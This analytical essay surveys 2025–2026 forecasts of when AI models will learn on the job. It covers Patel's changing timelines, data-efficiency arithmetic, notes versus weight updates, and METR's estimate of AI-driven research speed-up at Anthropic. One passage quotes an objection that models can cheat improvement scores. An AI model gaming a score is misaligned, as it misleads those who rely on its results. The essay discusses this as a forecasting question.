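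He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the practice with earlier AI expert systems. Companies once paid specialists to turn their knowledge into program rules, and they now pay doctors and academics to write questions and worked answers for training the models. Millidge saw this need for so much expert material as a sign that the models lack the core learning ability an AGI must have, and he moved his own timelines somewhat later.

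Patel also described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point. Labs prepare their slides differently, and the biologist will have a different small task tomorrow. In Patel's view, human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each lab or task.

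Patel accepted that it is more efficient to teach a model once to use browsers and other common tools than to have every copy learn them at work. But he argued that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. The name of the engineer's test server, Heron, is an example. No training environment could have taught it to the model, because the name didn't exist until her team chose it.

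The dilemma is weaker than it sounds, because the companies' spending is good evidence of what works now but poor evidence of what they expect later. A company that expects a human-like learner in three years still has products to sell this year. Patel later raised the same question with Dario Amodei, and Mowshowitz, commenting on the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, answered that extra data and reinforcement learning clearly work and learning on the fly doesn't. According to a response on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, the companies' stated goals shouldn't be given too much weight either, since the companies are simply going as fast as they can along their current path.

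In December 2025 Patel expected some company to release a feature called continual learning in 2026, but he thought human-level continual learning would take "another 5 to 10 years". That would be roughly 2031 to 2036, if anything a little later than his June estimate. He compared the process with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively and which developers are still improving. He therefore doubted that anyone would solve continual learning all at once, or that the first company to make progress would gain a decisive lead in the market.

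By June 2026 Patel had a better explanation of why training skills into models might fall short. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he considered why computer use had improved more slowly than coding, even though it is easy to check whether an online order went through. He argued that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it from exactly the same starting point. Coding tasks meet this condition because each copy gets its own identical set of files, but purchases on Amazon don't, because Amazon would block the bots.

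Companies can build imitation websites, and Patel thought that might soon solve computer use. But nobody can build an imitation court case, election campaign or new business where a model can try thousands of strategies. Each real attempt takes months or years and changes the world in which the next one happens. To learn from so few attempts, a model has to learn a lot from each. This is a better argument than the December dilemma because it identifies which abilities should lag and why. It is also testable, since it would be wrong if training on simulated tasks made models good at the unrepeatable ones.

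Patel had also become more hopeful about adding continual learning. In 2025 he saw no obvious way to do it, but a year later he wrote that architecture didn't seem to be the fundamental bottleneck and that several ideas for moving a session's lessons into the weights ought to work. He imagined an AI at the end of 2027 that works alongside someone for a week, gets a thumbs up and then trains its base model on what it learned. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people commonly assume.

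### A data gap that larger models cannot close

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks models have a more basic problem than memory. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases they haven't seen. He called this very fundamental. He was also puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their effect on the economy remained small. Poor generalisation would explain both, since developers can train models for the kinds of question that appear in tests but can't anticipate everything that comes up at work.

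Transformer reports that Sutskever agreed with Patel about continual learning. The two complaints are closely related. A system that could store every session in its weights would still do a job badly if it generalized wrongly from each one or needed 1,000 examples to generalize correctly. On this view, an overnight training step like the one Karpathy described would not be enough by itself.

Patel estimated the difference in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, also from June 2026. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and a million for one trained on 200 trillion. Patel described the gap as close to a million-fold, near the top of that range.

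One might hope to close the gap with larger networks, since these learn more from the same text and the brain has many more connections than any model has weights. Patel used a published formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, to show that this can't work for current methods. The formula estimates a model's loss, the size of its errors in predicting text, from the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

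loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

E is the error that no model can avoid, and A and B are constants. The second term is the penalty for a network that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. When a developer splits a fixed computing budget between network size and data to minimize error, the size penalty is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.82, times the data penalty. The two penalties then add up to about 1.82 times the data penalty.

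Now suppose the network becomes infinitely large, so the size penalty disappears. The data penalty can then grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss is back where it started. Because that penalty depends on D to the power 0.28, the saving in data is:

1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

So even an infinitely large network would need more than a tenth of the original data. Patel puts the saving at a factor of about ten and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

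The usual objection is that the comparison leaves out what people see and hear. Patel estimates that including it would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. With 100 billion for the person and 10 trillion for the model, the ratio falls to 100, still well above 8.5. He adds that people who are blind or deaf take in much less and have the same general intelligence.

Another objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 percent codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution may have found good rules for learning, but the genome is too small to hold what the weights store. This reply seems right, and it makes the search look more tractable, because a set of learning rules that fits in a genome can't be very long.

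The formula describes only how well networks predict text, and its constants come from experiments with finite models, so the infinite case is an extrapolation. It does not measure how efficiently a trained model learns within a session, where a few examples are often enough. Many researchers want to build on in-context learning because it is this fast.

Patel accepts that inefficient training often doesn't matter. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so training can be extremely wasteful and still be profitable. The inefficiency matters where there is little data to learn from, as with one firm's habits or one client's preferences. His argument therefore supports a late date for an AI that learns any job as a person does, but gives much less support to a late date for AI that does common kinds of work well.

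### A different kind of learner

Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik want a larger change. In March 2026 they proposed a system with one part that learns by observation, another that learns by action, and a controller that switches between them. A child learning to use a door handle does something roughly similar. She watches adults open the door, tries pulling the handle herself, and when that doesn't work, watches again to see which way the hand turns. She uses each kind of learning to guide the other, and switches between them without being told.

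In today's models, pretraining roughly corresponds to the first part, learning by observation, and reinforcement learning to the second, learning by action. But engineers in effect do the controller's job of deciding when to switch between them, and they finish before the model is released. Under the proposal, the system would make those decisions itself and continue to make them while it is in use.

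This is the most complete description of what a human-like learner would need, but also the hardest to turn into a date. A list of parts doesn't show how to build the controller, what it should aim for or how the system would avoid catastrophic forgetting while it switches. A conventional model might also get most of the benefit without the redesign. An agent that reads a manual, tries a command, sees an error and returns to the manual already alternates between observation and action, though what it learns doesn't outlast the session.

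Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, also expects systems that learn more like people do. When Patel put Sutton's view to Amodei in 2026, Amodei called it an interesting puzzle but said it probably didn't matter. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argued that language models start as blank slates in a way that people do not, and that in-context learning will fall somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. The first point repeats the evolution argument and has the same problem with the size of the genome. As for the second, in-context learning of that kind may be enough for many jobs, however human learning really works. Sutton's view is about which kind of system will succeed and doesn't imply a date.

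Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, studies what he calls brain-like AGI. Shapira's *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* presents this as the next generation of AI and says Byrnes expects a paradigm shift. Patel's December essay borrows one of Byrnes's arguments against the claim that companies are slow to use AI because new technology always takes time to spread. Byrnes points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and an AGI could do whatever they do. If so, slow adoption suggests that the models lack something. This is reasonable evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show that the gap is in learning. Like Sutton's view, it doesn't imply a particular year.

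### Patel changes his mind

Patel was still using the saxophone analogy in August 2026. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* says that AI can't do whole jobs as competently as people if it has to write itself notes from one session to the next. Three months later, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and thought it plausible as early as 2027. He said that earlier in the year he would have answered "at least the better part of a decade".

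This replaces his estimate of 2032. He has not set a new date for learning on the job alone, but an AI that equals the best experts in every field would also have to match his video editor.

Patel still thinks current models learn poorly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, from 24 November, he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". But he has changed his mind about who will find a better way of learning. He now expects AI systems to become as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to make as much progress in a single year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

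A year earlier, in the December essay, he had ridiculed this idea by comparing it to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover an algorithm that people had failed to find for most of a century.

Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could solve almost no problems from a high-school competition. In autumn 2026, OpenAI announced that its system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the problem without those abilities.

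He also thinks AI research suits this kind of persistence better than mathematics does, because AI companies mainly want a recipe that works, while mathematicians want understanding. His example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

Cindy Wu objected on X that improving a score is easy and most of the work is defining one that models can't cheat. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. That example is a fairly good answer to his old joke. Current models lack the ability to learn quickly from little experience, and if researchers can measure that ability in a game that thousands of copies can replay, it is grindable in his sense. But a learning method that does well on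 new games might not work over six months in an editor's job, and checking that would take the full six months.

Patel paid for a study that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and it found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. He considers this good news for automation, since the data improved mostly through filtering text and generating synthetic text, which are jobs for AI researchers rather than experts in other fields. But this also means that much of the progress he expects AI to accelerate did not involve a new way of learning, so accelerating it might only produce better versions of the same kind of model.

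Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, comes to that conclusion in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He fully agrees that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, but he expects this to make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* is closer to Patel but describes a related handicap. The first automated researchers will draw on a large body of human writing about transformers, but no comparable body will exist for a technique they have just discovered. Forethought expects data problems of this kind to slow the acceleration but not stop it.

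Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* on 27 November, and said he had himself argued that extreme superintelligence could come soon. Erdil doubted that AI could speed up research enough for that with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, and his median for full automation was 2040. A tireless search could find the missing way of learning quickly if it is a combination of known ideas that nobody has tried yet, as Douglas says the transformer once was. If it depends on a question nobody has thought to ask, Ord's doubt about mathematics also applies to AI research.

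## The view that the gaps will close within a year or two

Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thought continual learning was close to a technical solution. Other people say that no breakthrough is needed, because an agent with fixed weights can rely on long context windows, saved notes and skill files (written instructions loaded when needed). A laboratory could prove the first claim by releasing a model that keeps what it learns, while the second depends on how well fixed-weight agents do jobs that take people months to learn.

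### Two forecasts from Anthropic

Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts the Big Technology Podcast, put Patel's complaint about continual learning to Amodei in an episode released on 30 July 2025. Amodei said there was "maybe some evidence" that this was another problem "not as difficult as it seems". The date and wording here are from the transcript in The Singju Post (2025). Transformer dates the reply to August and leaves out the "maybe".

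Amodei gave a precedent but didn't describe the evidence. He said that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but that developers had only needed to let a model write down its working and apply reinforcement learning. He expected scale and "a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve continual learning in the same way.

He also sketched a possible method with two loops, an inner one in which an agent learns during one episode and an outer one in which it learns over many. In the example of the engineer with the test server, a developer might reward the model for its results over ten sessions, so that saving the name Heron in the first session would increase its reward. Patel made a similar suggestion to Karpathy three months later but didn't persuade him.

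Progress in reasoning is an encouraging precedent, but not a very close one. Reinforcement learning improved reasoning first on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. Most sessions of office work can't be checked this way, and what a model should learn from a session may not be clear for months.

Douglas said in December 2025 that continual learning would "probably" get solved "in a satisfying way" the following year. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), a blog post with running commentary from an AI persona, traces his forecast to the No Priors podcast. Both gu-log and Transformer drop the "probably", so people have now repeated both Anthropic forecasts with more confidence than the originals expressed. In the widely quoted remark, Douglas doesn't explain why he chose that date or what would count as satisfying.

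According to gu-log, researchers at Google DeepMind also pointed to 2026, which would suggest that the optimism isn't confined to one company, but the post names none of them. Ali Behrouz of Google Research, lead author on the much-discussed Nested Learning method, was far more cautious. When an investor asked how far his results went towards continual learning, Behrouz said they might be enough, "but I doubt that", Transformer reports.

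In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said there was a good chance that Anthropic would solve continual learning "within the next year or two", or by February 2028. Patel also asked when he himself would be equally happy with a human editor or an AI, if each had worked with him for six months. Amodei's hunch, which he put at about 50/50, was one to three years. He was at least 90 percent sure of reaching that general level within ten years, which is roughly when Karpathy's decade ends. His remaining doubt was mostly about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

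Both men have a stake in these forecasts. Douglas works for Anthropic, which sells AI systems, and Amodei runs it. By July 2025 the company had raised almost $20 billion from investors, who have more reason to invest if the product's main weakness is about to disappear. Douglas and Amodei may also know things that outsiders don't. Amodei told Kantrowitz that Anthropic doesn't discuss publicly why Claude is so good at code, so his "evidence" may have been an unpublished result or merely a general impression. He also volunteered a 20 to 25 percent chance that models would stop improving sometime in the next two years.

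Anthropic's spending doesn't show how seriously to take Amodei's forecast. Patel asked him why a company that expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" so soon wasn't buying as much computing power as it could. Amodei answered that revenue might lag behind the technology, and that ordering computing power on the assumption that revenue would grow tenfold a year could bankrupt Anthropic if the growth came a year late.

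### Reading instead of remembering

Alongside his forecast, Amodei has always argued that AI could transform the economy without continual learning. He asked Kantrowitz to imagine a Nobel Prize winner who could never absorb another textbook. That would be a serious handicap, but ten million such people would still make a lot of discoveries in biology. In February 2026 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he doubted continual learning was necessary, and that leaving it out might even be a way to keep AI systems safe, since an agent with fixed weights stays the same however many people use it.

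Amodei's best example is programming. A new programmer may need six months to learn a company's code, whereas an agent reads the code into its context window and starts work. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the code was not one of the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. Patel replied that programmers are unusual because the code is a written memory of the project. Amodei took this as a concession. If reading the code is enough, the new programmer would need six months only because people read code slowly.

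I would not expect that to hold for every job, and Patel had a second doubt about the example.

In a study from the previous year, experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20 percent slower. Amodei, who was judging his own company's product, said the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous. He put the overall speedup from coding models at a fairly modest 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months before.

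In the video editor example, Amodei said the AI would take control of a computer screen, watch Patel's earlier interviews, read what people wrote about them online, study the history of his edits, and ask him and his staff questions. It would then use what it had learned to do the job. This depends on models becoming reliable at operating a computer. Amodei recalled that their scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in a year and a quarter.

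Patel objected that people still did even text tasks, which need no computer use. He rated models "maybe" seven out of ten at choosing clips from a transcript, and he had no way to help them improve. In June 2025 he had rated them five out of ten on his text tasks. Both scores are offhand, but if they are at all reliable, the work improved while the models' weights stayed fixed between releases.

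How large a context window would the editor need? At Patel's rate of 2,000 words heard or read per hour, a person working eight hours a day for 125 days takes in:

2,000 × 8 × 125 = 2 million words

That is only a little more than the windows of one to two million tokens that several companies offered by early 2026. The calculation supports Amodei's view, although it leaves out the footage, which takes up far more space than words. He has also talked about a window of 100 million words, roughly what he thinks a person hears in a lifetime, and told Patel that engineering is the only obstacle.

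The engineering is considerable. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, each token takes up 320 kilobytes of cache and the weights take up 140 gigabytes. At one token per word, the caches would come to:

2 million × 320 kilobytes ≈ 655 gigabytes

100 million × 320 kilobytes ≈ 33 terabytes

For a single user, the first is nearly 5 times the size of the model and the second about 230 times. Developers can shrink the cache, but a lifetime of words would still be expensive to keep ready. Patel pointed out that context windows grew from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and have grown much more slowly since. He also pointed out that users find models get worse as the window fills. Amodei suggested that models get worse in this way when a company trains them on short contexts and then sells them with long ones.

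### Notes that grow into skills

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the White House on AI, changed his mind in February 2026 after using two new coding models, Codex 5.3 and Opus 4.6. When he gave Opus a complex project, it searched his computer for similar ones. It might notice that a dataset had caused trouble two months earlier because it needed an extra preparation step, and plan for that step this time. Opus did this without a new architecture, and Ball struggled to see why it wasn't on-the-job learning, since a software engineer would pick up the same lesson over weeks of work.

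Ball's agent could learn from the earlier project because the files recorded what had gone wrong. If a colleague had only explained the problem over lunch, the agent would have had nothing to find. The example shows that the lack of weight changes matters less than many people assumed in 2025, at least for someone whose work leaves a thorough written record.

Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, has a recipe for creating such a record. All useful feedback goes into a notes file that the agent reads at the start of every session. When a section gets long, it becomes a skill. The engineer's first correction might add the line "test server: Heron". After a month of corrections, the section on testing might run to several pages, so the agent would move it to a skill file and leave a one-line pointer in the notes. The details would then take up room in the context window only when somebody wanted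 to run tests. Paleka thinks notes and skills are enough, without fine-tuning. A person can also read the notes and delete a mistake, which is much harder to do with a model's weights.

Nathan Lambert made a broader version of the argument, calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that researchers find irresistible but don't need to solve. He expected larger systems with more context to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz expected skills and context to be "plenty good enough", and in February 2026 predicted that this would be clear within the year.

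The economist Samuel Hammond offered a technical reason to take context seriously. He described the key-value cache as a fast, temporary update to the weights. A simplified attention layer shows what this means. Let q be a list of numbers representing what the network is looking for at the current token. A layer with weights W would turn q into Wq. Attention adds something for each stored token i, namely its value vᵢ multiplied by how well its key kᵢ matches q:

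Wq + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (W + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

The right-hand side is the output of a layer with weights W + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. The stored tokens therefore have the same effect as an addition to the weights, although W never changes. One step of gradient descent on such a layer also adds a sum of this form, with errors in place of values and inputs in place of keys. Real attention layers rescale the matches before using them, so the equivalence is exact only in simple cases.

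What the cache adds to the model disappears when the session ends. Hammond expects researchers to train a separate network that turns the cache into a small permanent weight change. The next session would then start with an empty cache and a slightly different model, and developers could test whether the new model otherwise behaved like the old one.

That second step is much harder than the equation suggests. A cache keeps a separate entry for every token. In Llama 3 each key is a list of 128 numbers, and one matrix of the kind in the equation can store independent values for at most 128 such keys. A model has many of these matrices, but compressing a long session into a small weight change still means discarding most of it, and requires some way to choose the parts that will matter next month. Hammond's argument explains why in-context learning is so capable, but it gives little help in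 estimating when models will consolidate memory.

### Why frequent new models favour notes

Hammond and Mowshowitz also doubt that changing a model's weights for each user would be worth the trouble. Companies release a better base model every few months, and a weight change made for one model doesn't work on the next. The user must either repeat the training or keep using the old model, whereas notes can move to the new model the same day.

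Suppose, with invented figures, that training an add-on for one user costs $300 and saves $50 a month compared with using notes. The add-on takes six months to recover its cost, so it is worth making if the base model lasts a year but not if the model is replaced after four months.

The same calculation shows how the argument could fail. A company could keep its training examples and use them to train a new add-on for each base model. At $100 each, the add-ons would be worth the money even if a new model came out every four months. A better base model still won't know what a particular team calls its server. Frequent releases reduce the value of a weight change mainly when the new model would have learned the same thing anyway.

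Running costs are also a strong argument against giving an individual a whole new set of weights, but a weak one against doing so for a large company. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and the same fetch can serve thousands of conversations. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently with more than 2,400 conversations at once. One person with a private set of weights might pay over 100 times as much for the same computing, while a large company could have enough traffic to run its own copy efficiently. Small add-ons like LoRA avoid most of the problem because everyone still shares the base model.

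AI companies also have a commercial reason to build continual learning, even if customers could manage with notes. A programmer can now start a project with Codex and finish it with Claude. Patel expects switching to become harder once a model has months of experience with a firm in its weights, because it would be like firing an employee and training a replacement. The supplier could then charge more.

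### What arrived in 2026

By late November 2026, the most widely used products still kept their lessons as text. A few start-ups were trying to change the weights.

| Approach | Where it keeps the lesson | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, past transcripts and skill files | Text read back into the context window | In everyday use |
| Trajectory | Weights of an open model, retrained on feedback from a customer's work | On offer to companies |
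| Engram | Weights that hold a team's knowledge | Start-up developing the method |
| Google's sleep framework | Slow-changing parts of the weights | Published research |

Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, comes closest to Douglas's forecast. According to Inc. Russia, a customer connects the platform to its own software, collects data on how well an openly available model performs, and lets the system retrain the model automatically. Harvey uses it to analyse contracts and Rogo to value businesses. The weights change with experience, and people keep control of the training. Patel's modest prediction that some company would release a feature called continual learning in 2026 therefore looks about right.

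But the retraining serves a specialised task at one company. A model for contracts can get worse at poetry without doing its job less well, so catastrophic forgetting matters less than it would in a general assistant. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram's more ambitious plan to make a model know a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. The description comes from an investment firm and is not a test result.

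The research results don't support the forecast either. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* notes that the paper behind the sleep framework had been public since September 2025, before Douglas spoke, but the article still discusses what would happen "if this design ships". The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edits its own weights to improve at mathematics, but every session starts from the original weights, so the gains don't accumulate.

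With a month left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong unless good notes are enough to satisfy it. Agents can already use saved notes to avoid asking again for the name of the test server. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, described a much stricter standard to Transformer. He wanted a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and add the new knowledge without overwriting the old. No product on sale in 2026 did this, and in November Patel still did not have his AI video editor.

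Mowshowitz's forecast did better, though not as well as he hoped. Agents that reread old work became useful to people like Ball, but it was still unclear whether this was good enough, since Patel and many researchers disagreed. If Mowshowitz meant twelve months from February, he has until early 2027, and Amodei has a year longer. Amodei's position is also hard to prove wrong, because if continual learning doesn't arrive, he can say it wasn't needed.

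Traders in the prediction market on a breakthrough before 2027 were never very confident. The price of *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* implied a 37 percent chance in mid-September 2025 and 40 percent in late October, and traders had staked only about 1,258 units of play money by then. Those prices predate all the developments of 2026. Under the market's rules, saved notes wouldn't count as a conceptual advance, and the sleep framework could count only if a publicly accessible model used it. The products above would make a "yes" hard to justify, but a new design that handled long contexts much better could still qualify.

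A later Manifold question, *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?*, is a better test of memory consolidation. It resolves yes if one of the ten highest-ranked models on LMArena, a site where users vote on answers, can store new information in its weights while in use, and ordinary users can get the feature. Memory stored as text does not count, because it gives the model information without changing the model. Traders put the chance of a release by the end of 2027 at 38 percent in December 2025 and 57 percent in May 2026. The later estimate is close to Amodei's "year or two". But a model could meet these rules while learning much less from six months of work than a person would.

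## The view that automated AI research will bring the date forward

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research, after which years of ordinary progress may take months and the remaining gaps, including memory, may close at about the same time. These forecasters don't give a separate date for memory. In their view, the date when models learn on the job depends mainly on when research speeds up and by how much.

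### Kokotajlo's answer to 2032

Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in June 2025, in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website under the essay in which Patel chose 2032. He agreed with most of the essay. He expected a "superhuman coder" (an AI that outdoes the best human programmers) in early 2028, which he thought roughly matched Patel's date for an agent that could do a business's taxes. Their only serious disagreement was about learning on the job, which Kokotajlo thought had a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

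He argued that algorithms would improve faster once AI could write code better than people, and faster still once it did all of the research, so an innovation that seems to belong in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. He didn't propose a solution to the memory problem.

The size of the speed-up he needs is easy to estimate. Suppose learning on the job required seven years of ordinary research from mid-2025, in line with Patel's date. By March 2028, researchers would have done two and three-quarter years of it, leaving four and a quarter. To finish in the last ten months of 2028, they would have to go about five times as fast:

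4.25 years ÷ 0.83 years ≈ 5

In Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, the leading company improves its model's memory in stages rather than solving the problem all at once. It gives the model another short round of training every week, and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. Kokotajlo described the early 2027 version as a "janky unprincipled solution" that better methods replace in the middle of the year.

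Under the weekly schedule, if an engineer mentions the test server Heron on Monday, the model might have trained on her remark by the following Monday. Under the daily schedule, she would wait one night, which is close to the overnight step that Karpathy found missing. But a single mention among millions of conversations would hardly change the weights, and daily training leaves little time to check whether the model has forgotten something else. More frequent updates mostly require engineering and money, but learning a fact from one remark is harder, and *AI 2027* relies on faster research to make it possible.

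In a conversation with Ege Erdil that Patel published in November 2026, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected limits such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" after that, leaving AIs that learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. His dates have moved earlier since June 2025, when his median for the intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI improvement, was 2028. He had pushed that median back by a year, partly because agents weren't quite as good as he had expected.

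Patel's introduction has Kokotajlo expecting superintelligence in 2027, but Kokotajlo's own wording is more cautious. He thinks a large acceleration after automation is more likely than not, which leaves room for it to fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that automation in 2027 has a 55 percent chance, that a large acceleration then has a 75 percent chance, and that this acceleration has an 80 percent chance of solving memory:

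0.55 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.33

The combined probability is only one in three, even though each step is more likely than not. The possibility of automation in 2028 or 2029 adds to the total probability, but for a later date.

### How much time a faster pace saves

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that closing a gap takes eight years of research at today's pace. After two years at that pace, six years of work remain. The remaining work takes three years if the pace then doubles, or 0.6 years if it rises tenfold.

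The last column of the table assumes that two of the eight years are trials in real workplaces, which have to come at the end and can't go any faster.

| Pace after two years | Gap closes if all the work speeds up | Gap closes if two years of trials cannot speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 8 years | 8 years |
| 2x | 5 years | 6 years |
| 10x | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |

When all the work speeds up, doubling the pace saves three years, going from 2x to 10x saves another 2.4, and even an infinite pace would save only 0.6 more. When the speedup starts therefore matters a great deal. If the tenfold pace begins after four years instead of two, the gap closes after 4.4 years instead of 2.6.

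The length of the trials also matters, since a full test of Patel's video editor would take six months. Kokotajlo's quick finish is more plausible if researchers can find short tests that predict how well a model will learn over a long job.

### Whether research can speed up on the same chips

Erdil told Patel that he disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from what its models generate. Better AIs use these resources more efficiently for research, which produces still better AIs, and this continues long enough that ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, and thought the evidence too weak for a higher figure. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

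The supply of chips can limit AI research because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a project takes six days of thinking and programming and four days of running experiments, researchers who thought and programmed instantly would still need the four days, so they would finish projects only 2.5 times as fast. To do much better with the same chips, they would have to learn more from each experiment, perhaps by trying ideas on smaller networks or stopping bad runs early. Automated researchers might be very good at this, but an idea that works in a small network can fail in a large one.

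The other difficulty is that ideas may get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research that AI systems can do on the same chips, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If the second doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, it takes:

12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months

If the required research keeps growing at that rate, the third doubling takes just under 7 months and the fourth about 5. If each doubling instead needs twice as much research as the last, they all take 12 months. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

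In the fastest of these cases, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 48 months, which can't happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this kind of growth requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero. Training and testing a model takes time, so the doublings can't keep getting shorter forever. But growth could still be faster than exponential, and a few quick doublings might be enough to solve memory.

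The 13 years between Erdil's 2040 and Kokotajlo's 2027 exaggerate how far apart they are on memory, because Erdil's date is his median for "full automation". Patel doesn't define the term in his introduction, but it seems to cover much more than AI research. In an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Erdil put an AI that could do everything a remote worker can at around 2045. He also expects AIs to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. Someone with those views could easily expect useful learning on the job well before 2040.

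### The speed-up measured at Anthropic

Most of the evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from one company. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. "Leading" means doing a task from start to finish under human supervision. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work.

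Claude's 26 percent share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up the whole. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with the other work, or lower because checking its output takes time.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. After the report, Anthropic let METR spend 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

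METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the current pace of progress is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. METR compared benchmark scores over time for the company's models, including three that it hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Anthropic had published lower estimates with its Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 models.

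| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and describes the twofold speed-up as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. It also surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

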